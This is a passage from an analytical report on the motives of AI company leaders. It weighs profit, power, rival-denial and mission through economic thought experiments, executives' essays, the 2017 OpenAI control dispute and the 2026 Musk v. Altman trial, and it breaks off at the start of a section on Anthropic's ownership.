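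He also asked for regulation that could cost him money. In January he had been wary of regulation and wanted governments to impose no more burden than necessary. By June he wanted outside testers to examine every model above a certain size, including Anthropic's, and wanted the government to be able to block the release of any that failed. A rich company can afford such tests more easily than a new one can, but a company that expected to win everything would be taking quite a risk by letting the government block its best product.

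Axios summarises proposals that two other leaders made in the same few weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued on 28 July that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would guard against a future in which a few companies and governments were in control. He evidently shares Altman's fear or finds it useful, since warning against a few powerful AI companies also promotes his own. The argument is slightly odd coming from him because Meta is already powerful, as the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed on 14 July that a standards body, paid for by the industry and overseen by the federal government, test models before release. This shows that he thinks the models are dangerous, but not what he expects the first company to gain.

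### Are they only selling?

A sceptic can explain these statements without assuming that anyone believes in a decisive advantage. Leaders attract capital by describing an enormous prize, and they become authorities on handling an enormous danger by warning of it. The New Republic points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after Amodei published his January essay, and calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. The magazine also says his remedies were too modest for someone who really thought AI might destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

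The $30 billion raise came seventeen days after Amodei's essay, but that timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody raises that much from scratch in seventeen days, so talks with investors had almost certainly begun before the essay came out. At most, Amodei chose a convenient moment to publish it. The point about modest remedies was stronger, but it became somewhat weaker in June, when he asked for a government veto.

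The magazine also argues that a leader who believed his own warnings would still have to raise the next thirty billion. If his company stopped development, its employees would leave for competitors, its investors would sue and its valuation would collapse, while China would carry on. This is plausible, so we can't judge from a leader's fundraising whether he is sincere.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, makes a more careful case about authority. He read two essays from the autumn of 2024 closely and compared them: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. He found four moves in both:

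- The writer sets himself apart from the hype and then makes huge predictions anyway. Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to foresee the end of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of history, when it is really the result of decisions by particular companies and investors.
- He admits that there are risks, but they don't change the forecast.
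- He makes his company seem necessary to the good future without discussing its competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett also notes that "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, which closely resembles the shift from country to company.

Barkett examines only two essays, and he says he has no evidence about how readers responded to them. He thinks the two companies' shared position pushes their leaders towards this kind of writing, but without essays by leaders in other positions for comparison, it is hard to know whether the position is responsible or whether executives simply write about the future this way. The larger problem for this report is that close reading can't distinguish belief from salesmanship, because someone who sincerely expected AGI to transform the world and happened to run an AI company would write much the same essay. Neither essay discusses competitors,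 so we also can't tell from them what either leader thinks would happen if a competitor reached AGI first.

Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. He thinks the view that the essays are just signals to investors and regulators is incomplete. In his view, the essays also help create the role of authorised steward of humanity's technological future, and that role partly shapes the interests of the person who fills it. If he is right, it is too simple to ask whether the men believe their claims or are selling them, because a man who has spent years telling the world that his company is needed to see AGI through safely has acquired a reason to make sure that it does, even if he first said so to raise money.

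Leaders have said similar things in private, which is the best reply to the sceptic. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which *Not for Private Gain* quotes from the court file of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Altman was expressing the denial motive, wanting to keep control from Google, years before there was a chatbot to sell. The founders' private emails from 2016 to 2018 are even blunter.

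Altman's email was private, but it was also a kind of pitch, because he was writing to a very rich man who went on to become OpenAI's main early backer. Still, the email shows that companies did not invent this talk recently to impress the stock market or frighten Congress.

A more recent example comes from inside OpenAI. In October 2026 Altman told employees about three ways in which the development of superintelligence might be made safe, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The details reached Chinese readers in Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). One was an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Another, which he called the Demis plan after Hassabis, was for the main AI laboratories to merge. Under the last, the Eliezer plan, a single company would get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else,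 or, in the words of The Information's headline, melt their GPUs. (GPUs are the chips that run AI, and the name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades.)

Altman told his staff that he opposed the Eliezer plan and preferred the international agency, but that OpenAI could not risk giving up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree. He had to expect some of his remarks to leak, and he had to keep his staff motivated, so the remarks can't be read as a confession. But if the talk of overwhelming advantage were only for investors, one would expect him to drop it among colleagues. Instead, he told them that the industry had discussed one company disabling all the others, and he described this as a real possibility.

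Altman treated a single winner as one of three possible outcomes, and he has said publicly that he expects many companies to prosper. His words support premise 1 if "expect" means "take seriously enough to plan for", but not if it means "think more likely than not". Taking a single winner seriously enough to plan for it may be enough to change how a company behaves.

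## How to tell a company seeking power from one seeking profit

A company that plans for a single winner may want to win only for the money, but premise 2 requires a motive beyond profit. To test that premise, we need to know what people with such a motive would do differently from people who want only profit.

### What each motive is a wish for

One could ask the owner of an AI company to compare three futures, with the same amount of money in each. The owner controls AGI in the first, and a rival controls it in the second. In the third, nobody controls it, perhaps because many companies have it and none is far ahead.

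Someone with only a profit motive doesn't care which future comes about. Someone with a power motive would pay to have control instead of nobody having it, and the most they would pay, *P*, measures how strong the motive is. Someone with a denial motive would pay to have nobody in control instead of the rival, up to some amount *D*. So:

- value of winning = money + *P*
- value of a rival's winning = money − *D*

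For a pure profit-seeker, *P* and *D* are both zero. Another company may have large values of both. Glaser, a political scientist who studies military strategy, argues that older theories overlooked "insecure greedy" states, which want to expand and are also afraid.

A power motive needn't be selfish. An owner who wanted control over AGI to give away the medicines it developed would still have a large *P*, because the definition doesn't depend on what the control is for. *Keep the Future Human* describes the racers as mostly seeing themselves this way, each "banking on being the best holder of that power". Such people may do less harm than greedy ones if they win, but they are harder to buy off.

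A denial motive doesn't require ambition. A farmer may buy the next field only to stop someone building a factory on it. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Musk was "obsessed" with the idea of Demis Hassabis and his bosses at Google dominating the most powerful technology in the world. That fear would be a denial motive, whatever else Musk wanted.

A sincere mission, unlike a desire for power or profit, is the wish for AGI to turn out well, whoever builds it. Such a mission can lead someone to seek power if they decide that nobody else is fit to build AGI, but they should then be willing to give up that power to someone better suited.

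Founders also commonly want to run their own firms, whatever the industry. In 1998 the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham called off what would have been the largest merger ever because their top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) mentions the case and reports an experiment. On average, subjects were willing to hand a decision to someone else only if doing so was worth at least 16.7% more than keeping it, and this premium grew with the stakes.

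This attachment to deciding things isn't necessarily a love of power, so a founder who clings to a company may just want to be left alone. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, found that the attachment came more from a dislike of interference than from a love of power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), which reports experiments in France and Japan, found that only a desire for self-reliance explained it.

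### Why racing proves nothing

Suppose $100 billion of extra computers would raise a company's chance of being first by one percentage point, and the winner will earn $20 trillion. The extra chance is worth $200 billion, so the company buys the computers, and it buys them quickly because its rival has made the same calculation. Leaders who cared nothing for money but valued control at $20 trillion would buy the same computers just as quickly.

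Formal models of races also leave open whether the prize is profit or power. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analyse a race in which companies can go faster by neglecting safety. They call the prize "profits" for convenience, but note that it could also be market share or economic power.

An observer can't easily tell that a company is overpaying, because nobody knows how much money is at stake. If the observer did know, and the company spent $250 billion on that extra percentage point, at least $50 billion of the spending would need some explanation other than profit. But a company that was too optimistic about its market would overpay too.

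Governments have the same trouble judging each other's motives. Glaser (GW Research, 2011) distinguishes greedy states, which want to change the existing order, from states that want only security, and points out that a state preparing to defend itself can look just like one preparing to attack. A company with a denial motive likewise looks much like one with a power motive, because being first is the surest way to stop a rival from being first.

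### The case that it is all about money

A sceptic has a good case that profit explains the whole AI race, because the possible market is enormous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, describes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. That is what Anthropic would earn in a year if it captured the whole market, which reportedly includes all the work that AI could do. One per cent of $30 trillion would be $300 billion a year, nearly four times Anthropic's run rate in October.

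The haste also makes commercial sense, because customers switch companies quickly. OpenAI lost first place in sales within a few months, so a company that paused for a year could expect to lose much of its business. Such a market can lead even companies that want only money to behave very badly. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, compares winner-take-all markets to sport, where athletes have more reason to take drugs the further the winner's reward exceeds the runner-up's. He argues that companies in these markets likewise have more reason to corrupt politicians for a small advantage.

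Even the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, which looks most like an attempt to gain a permanent lead over everyone else, has a commercial explanation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's securities filing, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Anthropic to be claiming that its business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

Idealism is not strong evidence against a profit motive either. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with no business model, but AI Now Institute (2024) argues that its founders had profit in mind all along. Technology billionaires, Amazon and leading venture capitalists provided the seed money, and low interest rates meant there was no rush for a return. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's fears about AI are genuine but thinks they matter less to him than his commercial ambitions, since he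 was "not worried enough to delay going public".

The weakest part of this account is the size of the prize. Fred Hickey, a technology analyst whom Nolan quotes, calls the $30 trillion figure absurd, because the entire American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. If he is right, a company that spent as though the figure were true would need some other reason. But the sceptic can manage with a much smaller prize. Anthropic reportedly hopes for annual sales of close to $200 billion by the end of the decade, and four and a half years of such sales would match its $900.9 billion of commitments for computers and the like. (It would also have to pay its staff.)

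Profit is enough to explain how much the companies spend and how fast they move, but it would not explain a company knowingly giving up money for control. To find such a company, we have to look at choices where money and control conflict.

### Three offers

**The sale test.** Suppose the leading company has an even chance of winning the $20 trillion, which makes its lead worth $10 trillion. A buyer offers $10 trillion in cash for the company, including all control over whatever it builds. An owner who seeks only profit sells, and probably prefers the certain payment to the gamble. An owner who also values control at $8 trillion holds out for $14 trillion, because selling also means giving up an even chance of that control, worth $4 trillion.

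The price an owner with a denial motive will accept depends on who is buying. If the buyer is a feared rival that already has the other half of the chance, the sale makes the rival's victory certain. With a *D* of $8 trillion, that costs the owner $4 trillion, so they too want $14 trillion. If they trust the buyer, they sell for $10 trillion. It is therefore best to make the offer twice, once from each kind of buyer.

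Refusing to sell doesn't prove that an owner seeks power, because the owner may just be optimistic about the company's chance. An owner who put that chance at 70% would also ask for $14 trillion, even without caring about control. A profit-seeker should also refuse if they expect that a buyer who gained a decisive advantage could take the $10 trillion back.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, ran a similar test in a laboratory. Two players would each receive $12.30, but one of them could pay up to $2 for the right to set the other's payment at anything from nothing to $16.30. To check whether payers just wanted the other player to get a particular amount, the experimenters later offered them the same result at the same price, without the choice. About 28% of subjects gave up more than a tenth of their own money to choose, but nothing to get the same result without choosing,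 so they had been paying for power over another person.

A tenth of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, but an experiment involving $12.30 can't support an extrapolation that large. The experiment does show that the power motive is common enough that we need no special theory of AI executives to think they might have it, and Pikulina and Tergiman expect people who have it to be more likely to seek positions of authority. Almost nobody paid purely for power when a computer would set the other player's payment at random. If AI leaders are similar, those who doubt that anyone could steer a superintelligence should want one less, though they could want just as much to stop a rival from building one.

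**The trusted-rival test.** Suppose the company is behind an equally capable rival, and an extra percentage point of chance of winning costs $250 billion. A profit-seeker values the point at $200 billion and declines, whoever the rival is. An owner who also has a *D* of $8 trillion values it at $280 billion and pays if they fear the rival. If they find the rival's aims acceptable, *D* falls to zero and they decline. An owner who had no interest in money and only wanted to keep a dangerous rival from winning could then stop competing altogether. The power-seeker, with a *P* of $8 trillion, pays whether or not they fear the rival.

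OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does, and to help that project instead. But Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the company's 2026 principles don't mention this promise.

This test is hard to rely on because trust is easy to withhold. Someone who wants power will tend to find a fault in every rival, and may sincerely believe each fault is real. The test works better if, before any rival is ahead, the owner says what sort of rival would be acceptable.

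**The capped-return test.** Suppose a law lets the owners keep at most $100 billion of what AGI earns but leaves them free to decide how people use it. Suppose also that an extra percentage point of the chance of winning costs $50 billion. Under the cap, that point is worth only $1 billion to a profit-seeker, who drops out. It is worth $81 billion to an owner with a *P* of $8 trillion, or to one with a *D* of $8 trillion and a rival they fear, so either of them carries on.

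OpenAI once gave a similar reason for capping its investors' returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap existed partly so that OpenAI would have no incentive to "capture value without bound".

The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study would work in much the same way. Companies would pledge a share of any gigantic profits to good causes. In the model, if they all pledged half and cared about those causes as much as about winning, the difference between winning and losing would shrink by half. But the model assumes that companies can divide the prize. A winner can give away half its money, but it is less clear how it would give away half its control. Bova and colleagues also note that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Someone who expected to gain the power to ignore the courts would not take a cap very seriously, even if they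 wanted only money.

| Motive | Sells to a trusted buyer for full money value? | Relaxes if a trusted rival is ahead? | Keeps racing once profit is capped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Yes | No | No |
| Power | No | No | Yes |
| Denial | Yes | Yes | Yes, against a feared rival |
| Mission | Yes | Yes | Yes, if racing does some good |
| Wish to run the firm | No | No | Only enough to keep the firm alive |

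An ordinary founder resembles a power-seeker in the first two columns and differs only in degree in the third. To tell them apart, it would help to offer both a further deal in which they run the company for life but an outside trustee decides what its AGI does. The ordinary founder can live with that, while the power-seeker loses what they wanted. Real arrangements seldom make this separation so clearly. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim to any money. That separates control from profit, but whoever runs the company still controls its AI.

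A mission is also easy to confuse with a denial motive. If every rival gave up, someone with only a denial motive could close the company, but someone with a mission, such as curing diseases, would still have a reason to keep it running.

### Where money and power run together

Some people want money because it buys power. Pikulina and Tergiman open their paper with Bertrand Russell's remark that such people have a motive that is "not economic". Someone with this motive might well pass for a profit-seeker in the sale test, since $10 trillion would buy many newspapers and election campaigns. For most purposes it is reasonable to treat them as one, because they will respond to a tax or a fine as any profit-seeker would, at least until they start spending the money. But if they expect the buyer to gain a decisive advantage, they should keep the company, because the money would then buy them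 little power.

The opposite case is a company that seeks power to protect its money. Such a company uses money to get political power and then uses that power to make more money, a cycle Zingales calls the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. According to ProMarket, firms with market power have the most to fear from expropriation, so they try to control the government before it can take them over.

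The East India Company is Zingales's best example. It received a 15-year monopoly in 1600, which ended up lasting 233 years. When Parliament licensed a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back.

By the definitions above, this is still a profit motive, provided the company would have given up its influence for a reliable guarantee of the same income. But the company had become the effective ruler of Bengal by 1764. After a drought there in 1769, it raised the land tax, and about one in three Bengalis starved. Knowing that a company wants only money helps predict what it will do, but is little reassurance to the people it already governs.

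The hardest case is the idea that money may lose its meaning after AGI. It could do so in two quite different ways. AI might make nearly everything so cheap that extra money buys little. A profit-seeker who believed this would have less reason to race, so a believer who raced anyway would probably want something else. (Land, fame and computers would stay scarce, so the belief would have to be rather strong.)

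Alternatively, whoever controlled AGI might decide who owned what. An owner with $10 trillion would then keep the money only if the winner allowed it. A pure profit-seeker who expected this would refuse to sell to anyone they didn't trust, because the payment might be worthless. They would also have reason to stop an untrustworthy rival from winning, in order to stay rich. They would act as if they had a denial motive, despite starting with no interest in control.

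This is the best support for premise 2, but it applies only if the advantage is very large. Almost anyone with something to lose would have reason to care who won if the winner could override property and law. But if the winner just put its competitors out of business, a person who cared only about money could sell at a good price and retire. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for leaders who expect something close to Bostrom's kind of advantage than for those who expect a permanent lead in the market.

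### Whose motive is it?

It isn't obvious that a company has motives the way an owner does. Its founders may want control while its investors want a return, and many of its staff may have joined for the mission. Zingales describes a view, common among economists, that a firm is just a "nexus of contracts" with no objectives apart from those of the people who sign them. He thinks this is reasonable for small firms but wrong for giant ones, where a few people hold a great deal of power and answer to hardly anyone. AI companies are now very large, but that is only a reason to look at the motives of the few people in charge, who may also disagree with each other.

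Suppose a company has five directors, and a feared rival offers the $10 trillion. Two directors want control, two want the money, and one would sell but doesn't trust this buyer. The board refuses by three votes to two. It would have accepted the same offer by three to two from a buyer the fifth director trusted. To an outsider, the company would appear to have a denial motive, although only one of its five directors has one.

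The law doesn't give Anthropic a single motive either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A board could cite that duty to justify turning down the $10 trillion, and perhaps also to justify accepting it.

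A company can be said to seek power if the people with the authority to decide would give up profit for control, and the rest of the company can't or won't stop them. Not everyone has to share that preference. An investor who wants only money still helps the company seek power by continuing to fund a power-seeking founder. One refusal to sell doesn't show that a company seeks power, because the people in the majority may have had different reasons for refusing. It would be better evidence if the company chose control over profit several times, with different buyers and different amounts of money at stake.

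Theories of international politics also treat each state as a single actor. Glaser says this is inaccurate but does it because it makes a state's choices easier to analyse. The simplification is riskier for a company with a closely divided board, where one departure can reverse a decision. Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham merged two years after their quarrel, once SmithKline's chief executive had retired.

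## The 2017 fight for control of OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with 55 staff and nothing to sell, and its founders had to weigh money against control. Four of them (Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) spent about six weeks bargaining over who would run a new company that might one day build AGI. Musk had supplied most of the laboratory's money, and Sutskever was its leading scientist.

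Their emails are public largely because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and each side released messages that helped its case. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a page meant to show that Musk had once sought the kind of company he was now suing over. Parts of several messages are redacted. The text of the most important email is better corroborated than most, because Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record in almost the same words. The evidence about calls and meetings is weaker, because the main accounts come from people with something to gain.

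### Fear of DeepMind and a shortage of computers

Musk feared Google before OpenAI had achieved anything. In February 2016, Brockman asked him how much to offer researchers whom Google was also courting, and Musk told him to offer more. In an email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that DeepMind, the Google laboratory that Hassabis ran, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that a DeepMind win would be very bad news because of the lab's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier, he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

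The phrase about one mind is Musk's, so it is evidence of what he feared, not of what Hassabis intended. Musk's fear is still relevant, because premise 1 and the denial motive are both about what people fear. He assumed there was a contest that somebody could win, and he can't have been worried about losing customers, since OpenAI had none.

In 2017 the founders realised how expensive the contest would be. Sutskever explained in June that university laboratories used to be able to compete with Google, because a large cluster let Google run more experiments but not bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, so the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and in July he estimated that Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had about 100,000. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10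 billion, but $10 billion was about 260 times the $38 million that Musk gave OpenAI in all.

Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips designed by the start-up Cerebras. He wrote that with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He was writing to a funder and had reason to make the stakes sound high. Still, the published parts of his email contain no revenue forecast, which is unusual in a business pitch.

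Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and suggested they were another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project, whose date he marked with two question marks. He apparently saw the company as a way to pay for computers, and was not sure its founders would keep it.

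### Musk's terms

On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota, and Musk wrote that evening that it was time for the next step. OpenAI says he then demanded most of the equity, control of the board and the job of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Brockman in a message that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. OpenAI also says Musk told the others on a call that he didn't care about equity personally, but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

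Late that month, Musk gave each of his co-founders a Tesla. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman saw the cars as an attempt to win their favor while Musk and Altman competed for their support. Brockman also testified that when the others proposed shared control, Musk thought for several minutes, refused and stormed around the table. *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Musk said he would stop funding the nonprofit until Brockman and Sutskever quit. Zilis called them that night to say it wasn't over.

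Musk's description of what he wanted is milder. In an email of 13 September he proposed a board on which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have a seat and he could appoint four people. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve, or to sixteen if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world. With sixteen directors he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. If everyone else they had invited was against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

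All but one of the existing directors had to approve each new one, so any two could block an appointment. If Musk's four appointees did as he wished, he could keep the board at seven and keep his majority for as long as he liked. He may well have meant to give up control, but the timing would have been up to him.

Altman later testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman also testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Both accounts come from Altman, whom Musk was asking the court to remove from his job. But the refusal to sign is consistent with the rule in Musk's email, which set no date for his majority to end.

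### "Unilateral absolute control over the AGI"

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September, however, they sent Musk and Altman an email raising concerns they said they had been afraid to mention. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he was insisting on being chief executive, a job he had said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge.

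Their argument held even if Musk had good intentions. He had assured them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that this power would fade, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Suppose Sutskever's departure would have set the company back two years in 2017, but only a week once AI was doing most of the research. Musk would then have had a strong reason to keep a promise to him in 2017, but very little reason by the later stage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because someone who expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use that strength later. Sutskever and Brockman wanted one possible remedy, which is to limit that person's control before they grow stronger.

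They described OpenAI's goal as making the future good and avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but they thought it was a bad idea to guard against that with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

The two co-founders were also suspicious of Altman. They credited him with standing his ground on the question of control when they were ready to ignore it, but they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he was after. They didn't see why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Since even they couldn't tell whether he was resisting Musk on principle or because he wanted the same job, outsiders should be cautious about inferring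 his motives from a few emails.

They also criticized themselves, admitting that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and that they hadn't pushed on control because their equity seemed good enough. This is one of the more credible passages in the email because it reflects badly on them. It also bears on premise 3, which concerns what people do when money and control call for different actions. The two had put money first for some weeks before they changed their minds.

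Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool providing free money for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But according to a note that a reader quoted in a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, he had privately lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found them childish at times, and wanted ten days away to think about how much he wanted to work with them.

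Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget of $1 billion to start with. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. Brockman's answer was to expand OpenAI, to try to remain a nonprofit, and to make clear that they would not destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. (He also called the moral high ground their biggest tool, so he knew that idealism had its uses.)

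Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, telling staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%". OpenAI set up its for-profit arm three months later.

### What the trial added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, his remaining claims were that the defendants had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he donated to into a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He sought up to $134 billion in damages.

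Testifying about the events of 2017, Musk said that new investors would soon have diluted his majority and that the others had gone back on what they had agreed. He thought they really wanted a for-profit company with "as much shareholder ownership as possible" for themselves, Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports. He also conceded that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI, the rival company he started in 2023. He objected to turning a charity into a business, but not to AI companies seeking profit.

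The best support for Musk's version came from Brockman's private journal. In 2017 Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same passage he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*. Brockman had put no money of his own into OpenAI. He testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the company's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

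OpenAI complained in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked Brockman's journal. He surely had, since litigants quote what helps their case. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes the journal as full of ambition and self-doubt, including an entry from August 2017 in which Brockman weighed money against the mission. Because he was asking himself a question in a diary he expected nobody to read, the entry is good evidence that he wanted the money, but much weaker evidence of how much he would have done to get it.

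The defendants talked mostly about control. Altman said they had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Sutskever, who was not a defendant, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake felt aggressive to him, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

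But some of the testimony on OpenAI's side was about ordinary business. Altman said he had been frustrated that Musk's proposed equity split didn't reflect the other founders' work. Brockman recalled Musk calling an early predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid", which made the others doubt that he had the patience to run the company (Bloomberg Law, *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI*, 2026). People who cared only about profit could have turned Musk down for either reason.

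The court did not decide between these accounts. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The limit was three years, and the jurors found that he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021, according to Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) explains that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. So there is no ruling on whether Altman and Brockman betrayed a charity or enriched themselves unjustly, or on what anybody wanted in 2017.

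Musk wrote afterwards that they had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they had done it. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh thinks such rulings can very rarely be appealed, because a time limit is usually a clear rule. Even a successful appeal would first address when the events happened, rather than the motives behind them.

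### What each founder seems to have wanted

Musk's fear of Hassabis is well documented, but wanting to keep AGI from Google doesn't easily explain his terms on its own. Shared control would also have kept AGI from Google, and he refused it. He might still have wanted control for that reason if he thought a committee would lose to Google. A profit motive doesn't fit very well either. OpenAI says it offered him equity without control several times after he left, and that he declined. His refusal is only limited evidence against a profit motive, because in 2018 he thought OpenAI had no chance, so its shares can't have seemed worth much to him.

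This leaves two possible motives, a wish for power over AGI or an ordinary founder's wish to run the firm, and Musk was already running Tesla and SpaceX. An offer to let him run the company while an outside trustee decided what its AGI did would have helped distinguish these motives, but nobody seems to have made one. The contract Altman described comes closest. If Musk did refuse to sign it, he wanted more than a strong start, but a founder who just didn't want to lose his job might have refused too.

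Sutskever is the clearest case of a denial motive. He objected to Hassabis having sole control and then to Musk having it, and he and Brockman wrote that they would happily give up their equity and personal control to keep working with Musk. In 2023 he helped remove Altman as chief executive, although his memo to the board was about lying, not ambition. His wish for an overwhelming lead in hardware is consistent with a denial motive, since he could have wanted the lead in order to stop Google.

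Brockman had both motives, and in September 2017 both gave him reason to reject Musk's terms. Those terms would have left Brockman with a smaller share of the company and Musk in control of the AGI, so Brockman's refusal doesn't show which bothered him more. A few months later, though, he urged that OpenAI try to remain a nonprofit, which would have left him with no shares. But he may have been telling Musk what Musk wanted to hear, and OpenAI had its for-profit arm within fourteen months.

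Money explains Altman's behavior least well. He says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. Yet he wanted to be chief executive so badly that it puzzled his colleagues. His original plan, in June 2015, was to share control among very few people. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use it when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him in 2023, testified that the reasons included his "resistance of board oversight". He was back within five days. His resistance is consistent with a power motive but isn't strong evidence of one, because many chief executives who give no thought to AGI also dislike their boards.

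These four were bargaining before there was any product to sell. They talked of an AGI dictatorship among themselves, with no customers to impress, so it was not just marketing. But the early date also makes their words weaker evidence, because giving up equity in a company that didn't exist yet was a small sacrifice. By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and anyone who turned down a deal over control would have been giving up real money, much of which belonged to other people.

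## What ownership, spending and contracts show about the companies' aims

Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, anyone who chooses control over money gives up a great deal of money, so recent conduct is better evidence about premise 3 (that the desire for control governs what the companies do) than the bargaining of 2017 was. Most of that conduct is consistent with every motive, but a few choices are harder to explain by the pursuit of profit and at least one by the pursuit of power.

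### Anthropic's founders and their single share

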